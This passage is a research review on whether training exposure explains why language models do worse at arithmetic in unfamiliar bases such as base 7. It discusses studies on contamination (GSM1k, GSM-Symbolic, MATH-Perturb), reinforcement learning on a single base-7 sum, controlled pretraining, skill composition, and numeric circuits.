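The value of σ for the first link rose from 0.51 to 0.79, which accounts for most of the improvement on pairs. Two models trained only on single problems reached 37.14% and 39.42% on pairs, little better than before. Training only on chains of five didn't work, probably because the model solved so few of them that it rarely received a reward. On long chains, even the best version scored far below what the product rule predicts, which is 47% for chains of five given 85.97% on single problems.

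The factor σ may reflect more than skill. It includes whatever pushes joint accuracy below the product, such as awkward wording in the links and an unfamiliar prompt format. Training on thousands of similar prompts would reduce those losses even if the model became no better at keeping track of results.

Gains on unchained problems provide some evidence that the model learned more than the format. After training on chains, its score on MATH500 rose from 64.2% to 69.2%, compared with 66.2% after ordinary training on GSM8K. On AIME 2024, its score averaged over 32 attempts per problem rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after ordinary training. However, the AIME gain amounts to fewer than two problems out of 30. Accuracy also improved on single GSM8K problems, so part of the transfer may reflect more reliable single steps.

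## Testing whether training exposure causes the gap

Models tend to score higher in more common bases, such as base 10, than in rarer ones, such as base 7, but this is only a correlation between accuracy and familiarity. Base 7 also differs from base 10 in how often columns carry and how many digits a number needs, and controls for difficulty may not account for every difference. To show that exposure causes the gap, researchers have to vary exposure while keeping everything else the same.

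Researchers have tried to test whether training exposure causes the gap by writing new problems as hard as the old ones and by training models on data whose contents are known. A third approach is to examine a model's internals to see whether it uses its familiar routine on the unfamiliar task. Most of this work concerns ordinary decimal problems, so it applies to base 7 mainly by analogy.

### Fresh problems as hard as the old ones

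Zhang and colleagues commissioned 1,205 problems, which they named GSM1k, to match the difficulty of GSM8K. They showed each writer three GSM8K problems and asked for a new one with the same number of steps. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Finally, they removed problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

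They also checked whether the new problems matched the old ones. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.36 new problems or 4.07 old ones, so the new ones were, if anything, slightly easier. Two older models, trained only on data from before 2021, also did about equally well on both sets, although they were too weak for this to be strong evidence.

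Extra difficulty therefore can't easily explain the drops of up to 8%. Models that were more likely to generate the GSM8K questions tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. This suggests that some questions had leaked into the training data, but the correlation leaves most of the variation in drops between models unexplained.

The largest drop also depended on the set-up. It was 13% in the first version of the study, which used 1,250 problems and a lower token limit. More than one thing changed between the versions, so the token limit may not fully explain the difference.

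Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of overfitting. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that the company had kept GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone. A strong model can probably solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones. By the same reasoning, a small gap between base 10 and base 7 wouldn't show that a model had seen little base-10 arithmetic.

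### What GSM-Symbolic found

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then automatically filled in each template 50 times to make new problems. In one original question, Sophie's nephew has 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 rings, and a tube of balls brings the total to 62 toys. The variants keep the story and the steps but change the people and quantities.

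The study covered 25 models, and the drops it charts range from 0.3 points for GPT-4o to 9.2 for an early Mistral model. But it seems to measure these drops from each model's score on the whole GSM8K test rather than on the 100 questions used to make the templates. Llama 3 8B has a charted drop of 1.3 points, but it scored slightly higher on the variants (74.6%) than on the 100 original questions (74.0%).

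Changing the names in the problems did little to reduce accuracy. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, scored 87.0% on the original problems, 88.6% with new names, 83.1% with new numbers and 79.1% with both. If the model had needed the exact wording to recall an answer, new names alone should have lowered its score. New numbers make a memorized answer wrong, but they can also make the arithmetic harder.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell by up to 65% on such problems. They hypothesised that language models can't reason logically and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from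 their training data. The kiwi error looks like a familiar routine misapplied, but a reader might also assume that any detail in a school problem matters to the answer.

### The objection to GSM-Symbolic

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) rerun the template test on 20 of the open models and argue that the evidence is too weak for a general claim about reasoning.

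Długosz and colleagues first object that 50 variants of one question are not statistically independent, because if the original is hard for a model, the variants probably are too. When they allowed each template to have its own difficulty and estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole templates, only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change in accuracy, even before any correction for testing so many models.

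They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase in range. After they accounted for number size, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

Finally, Długosz and colleagues changed the worked examples in the prompt. Two versions reworded the solutions, and two asked for Python code that a program then ran. In five of the eight models, the change in accuracy was not significant under any of the new prompts. Phi-2's drop persisted when the examples were reworded but disappeared when it wrote code, which suggests that it had trouble with the arithmetic rather than with setting up the problem. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, a mathematics model from Mistral, they found no explanation except patterns learned in training.

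The objection succeeds against the broad claim that language models can't reason, but it doesn't show that exposure had no effect on the other 12 models. A score on 100 original questions can easily be off by several points, so the test could miss a real drop of five or six points. All the models were also open, with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none was recent.

The statistical objection hardly affects the largest gaps between number bases. GPT-4 scored about 60 points lower in base 9 than in base 10, with 1,000 separate sums in each, and sampling error could not plausibly explain a gap that large. The objection matters more for a gap of a few points measured on 50 problems.

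The other two objections do apply to base arithmetic. Larger numbers in the variants are much like extra digits or carries in base 7, and they require the same matching. The prompt may have an even greater effect in base arithmetic, since 16 worked examples removed about four fifths of GPT-4's gap in base 9.

### Edits that make the known method fail

Changing the base makes a familiar method give wrong answers, while changing names and numbers usually doesn't. *MATH-Perturb* is closer to a base change in this respect. Huang and colleagues took 279 of the hardest MATH problems and had mathematically trained PhD students make a simple edit and a hard edit to each one. The original method still worked after the simple edit but not after the hard one. Both edits changed the answer while altering as little of the text as possible.

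Seventeen of the 18 models scored 10 to 25 points lower on the hard edits than on the simple ones. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, fell from 94.98% to 78.49%. However, the students were told to make the hard versions require more advanced mathematics, so the drop combines greater difficulty with any effect of habit.

The researchers checked whether models were answering out of habit by reading their errors on problems they had solved in an easier version. Based on 20 cases, they attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation. One edited problem asked for the smallest whole number that satisfied an equation, whereas the original had asked for all such numbers. In 5 of 20 trials, o1-mini solved the new equation correctly but gave two values, 10 and 13, instead of just 10.

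The simple edits provide better evidence about exposure. MATH comes with a training set, which developers are free to train on, and a test set, which they are supposed to leave out. Huang and colleagues used 164 problems from the training set and 115 from the test set, and reported accuracy on each:

| Model | Training set, original | Training set, simple edit | Test set, original | Test set, simple edit |
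|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.32% | 7.32% | 5.22% | 7.83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.12% | 35.37% | 24.35% | 26.09% |
| NuminaMath-7B | 51.22% | 44.51% | 33.04% | 33.91% |
| GPT-4o | 68.90% | 60.98% | 64.35% | 63.48% |
| o1-mini | 93.90% | 93.29% | 94.78% | 97.39% |

MetaMath-13B, whose developers built its training data from GSM8K and MATH, lost 25 points when the training problems were changed and none when the test problems were. Both groups of problems had the same kind of edit, so added difficulty is unlikely to explain the drop. Nearly all of the model's apparent skill on the training problems must have depended on having seen them. The differences for the next three models are in the same direction but small enough to be partly due to chance, and o1-mini doesn't show the effect.

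A tester could use this design for number bases with a model known to have trained on the sums that Wu and colleagues published in 2023. The tester would compare the model's results on those sums with its results on new sums from the same generator, which it almost certainly hasn't trained on.

### Training on a single base-7 sum

Researchers can also add the exposure themselves. *Learning-at-Criticality* used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on one problem, 6454502 + 1214210 in base 7, which equals 11002012. The prompt described column addition in detail.

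The researchers describe the model as unable to do seven-digit base-7 addition before training, but they don't give its accuracy. During training on one sum, its accuracy on that sum rose suddenly to 100%. Around then, it also solved about 7% of 128 new sums, or roughly nine. With further training, its accuracy on the new sums fell, while it still got the practised sum right. The researchers say that careful training near the turning point raised accuracy further, but they don't say by how much.

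Seven per cent is low, but coincidental matches would account for only about 1.5% of random seven-digit sums. If the seven columns are equally hard and errors are independent, a 7% score means the model got about 68% of columns right, which would give it 47% on two-digit sums. The 7% is probably a little too high, because the researchers took it from the best point in training.

A model can't learn base-7 addition from nothing by training on one sum. In the training sum, the columns that carry add up to 7, 8 or 9, including any carry. After training, the model also solved 3304461 + 1555230, where one column adds up to 10. It correctly wrote 3 and carried 1, so it wasn't just repeating carries from the training sum. Either it could already carry at 7, or it had learned to follow the rule in the prompt.

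The training method suggests that the model already had some ability. This kind of reinforcement learning relies on differences between good and bad attempts, so it has nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails. The model must therefore have reached 11002012 at least occasionally before it improved. Even very rare successes can be enough. In the same work, another model's success rate on a physics problem rose from about 0.01% to about 50%. A test with 32 attempts would almost certainly have recorded the initial rate as zero.

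Training may have taught the model mainly to line up digits correctly, and little about base 7. Before training, it began 3304461 + 1555230 by adding 6 and 0, although the last digits are 1 and 0. That alignment error would make the sum wrong in any base. To test this explanation, a tester could train a second copy of the model on one seven-digit decimal sum, with a prompt of the same form, and see whether its base-7 accuracy improves as much.

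The researchers tested the trained model only on other seven-digit sums in base 7, so we don't know whether the improvement extended to shorter or longer sums, to multiplication, or to base 8 or 9. If training on base 7 also improved performance in base 9, the model would probably have learned something general about carrying, or about following the prompt.

Easier sums in the training data might have helped. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a very simple model that has to follow a chain of links to its end. It proves that rewarding only the final answer can teach the model to go link by link, and that this method works on longer chains, as long as the training data includes enough short ones. Without enough short chains, the model learns almost nothing in any practical amount of time. A model that rarely gets seven-column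 sums right will get two-column sums right far more often, so short sums would give training many more correct answers to reinforce.

### Setting the exposure in advance

Nobody outside the company that trained a model like Qwen2.5-7B knows how much base-7 arithmetic it saw before the experiment began. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch, each on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, so lucky guesses didn't count.

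In one experiment, researchers first trained models on problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied reinforcement learning with problems of different lengths. On problems of the original lengths, reinforcement learning raised first-attempt accuracy but not Pass@128, which means the models had become more reliable at problems they could already solve.

On longer problems, the result depended on how hard the practice problems were. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could sometimes solve, raised Pass@128 by as much as 42 points. The improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the models had almost never solved before. Practice on problems that were much too easy or hard didn't have this effect.

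A second experiment varied training exposure directly. The same calculation can appear in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The first stage of training included one setting in problems of every length and a second setting only in very short problems. The researchers varied how common these second-setting problems were. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, in problems with up to 20 operations.

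When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the original training data, the models failed to transfer their skill to it. When it made up 1%, they succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, with gains of up to 60 points in Pass@128. The calculations were no harder in the second setting, and only the exposure changed. This is much stronger evidence that exposure causes the gap than any comparison between bases 8 and 9, because the researchers controlled exposure, while others had to guess it.

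The 1% threshold probably doesn't apply to large models. In this study, it amounted to about 100 million tokens. A leading model trains on trillions of tokens, so a topic could make up far less than 1% of its training data and still account for more than 100 million. Changing the base also makes the old routine give wrong answers, whereas changing the setting leaves the rules of arithmetic the same. The most direct test would be to train small models on decimal arithmetic plus different amounts of base-7 arithmetic and measure the default-altered gap in each.

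### Skills learned separately

Base-7 multiplication combines the familiar procedure of long multiplication with an unfamiliar rule for carrying. A model might know both and still fail to use them together. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training a model on two skills separately helps it with problems that need both.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems at a time. Training worked well on the separate skills. For example, accuracy on counting shapes in rotated polygons started at 13% and rose by nearly 70 points. But accuracy on the combined problems usually rose by only a few points, if at all.

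One pair of skills was finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial. The combined problems asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4, for which the answer is x² + 1. Training on the separate skills didn't help at all. But the combined problem also requires knowing that polynomials have common divisors just as numbers do, which isn't part of either skill. The failure may therefore come from not knowing this, rather than from an inability to combine the two skills.

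Some pairs did better, with combined accuracy rising by 7.5 points in one case and 15 in another. Replacing either skill with a similar one reduced the gain. Sun and colleagues suggest that skills combine more easily when they are closely related. Carrying at 7 and multiplying in columns seem closely related, so we can't tell from these results whether a model that knew both would fail at base-7 multiplication.

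Training on a familiar method could also lower accuracy on problems that needed a different one. Sun and colleagues tested problems that looked familiar but needed a new approach, and accuracy mostly stayed near zero. On one set about the rank of a matrix, accuracy fell from 70% before training to 40% afterwards, although the model had improved greatly on the ordinary version. This is perhaps the closest parallel to a decimal habit interfering with base 7, because more practice on the default task worsened performance on the altered one.

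### Whether the same internal units do the work

Training experiments show that exposure can change accuracy, but they don't show how it does so. One possibility is that a model has a routine for adding but fails to use it when a problem looks unfamiliar. De Varda and colleagues test this by identifying which of a model's units matter for sums written in digits and which matter for sums written in words.

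The researchers gave a model a sum, such as 44 + 22, and the same problem with the sign changed, 44 − 22. They then estimated how much each unit contributed to the model's preference for one answer over the other. For problems written in digits, they called the 1% of units with the largest contributions the "numeric circuit". They repeated this for problems written in English, Spanish and Italian words, and measured the overlap between sets as the number of units in both divided by the number in either.

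| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with numeric circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An overlap of 0.145 means about a quarter of the units in each set are shared. Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005, so even the Italian figure is well above chance.

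A model's use of the numeric circuit also helped predict which individual problems it would solve. The typical correlation was 0.38 in English and about 0.3 in Spanish and Italian. These correlations are modest, and circuit use predicted failures better than successes because a model that used the circuit could still go wrong for other reasons. In Llama 3.1 8B, a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its next token predicted success about as well as circuit use in English and clearly better in Spanish and Italian.

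De Varda and colleagues also tested whether the circuit's units contributed to the model's answers. While the model read the subtraction, they replaced the units' activity with the activity recorded during the addition. This tended to move the model's preference back towards the sum, most strongly on problems the model normally solved. Random units had a much weaker relationship with success.

The study makes an unused routine more plausible, although it doesn't measure exposure, and a model can use the same units for different calculations in two formats.

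### What the method would have to show in base 7

Applying the method to base 7 is harder, because using the decimal units is no longer clearly a good sign. "Sixty-six plus fifty" has the same answer as 66 + 50, so the routine for digits helps if the model uses it. In base 7, a decimal routine would give 116 instead of 146. A tester would have to look at the answers as well as the overlap:

| Use of the decimal units | Usual answer to 66 + 50 | Most likely explanation |
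|---|---|---|
| High | 146 | Part of the adding routine works in both bases, or the model converts internally |
| High | 116 | The familiar digits set off a decimal routine |
| Low | 146 | The model has a separate routine for base 7 |
| Low | Something else | No useful routine was set off |

The intervention could then test these explanations. With both prompts in base 7, the tester would copy the activity of the decimal units from 66 + 50 into 66 − 50. If this made 146 more likely relative to 116, those units would be helping the model add in base 7, whereas the opposite shift would mean they were a source of the error.

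The test would have to leave out coincidental matches. The model would also have to answer immediately, because the method measures activity at the end of the prompt, before the model writes any working. This could be a serious limitation, because small open models may solve too few base-7 sums without written working. De Varda and colleagues analysed individual problems only where a model had got at least 30 right. One- or two-digit sums would be the best place to start.

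To test whether exposure causes the gap, the tester would need several copies of one model, each trained on a different amount of base-7 arithmetic. If it does, the copies trained on more base-7 arithmetic should answer 116 less often, and their use of the decimal units should change along with their answers.
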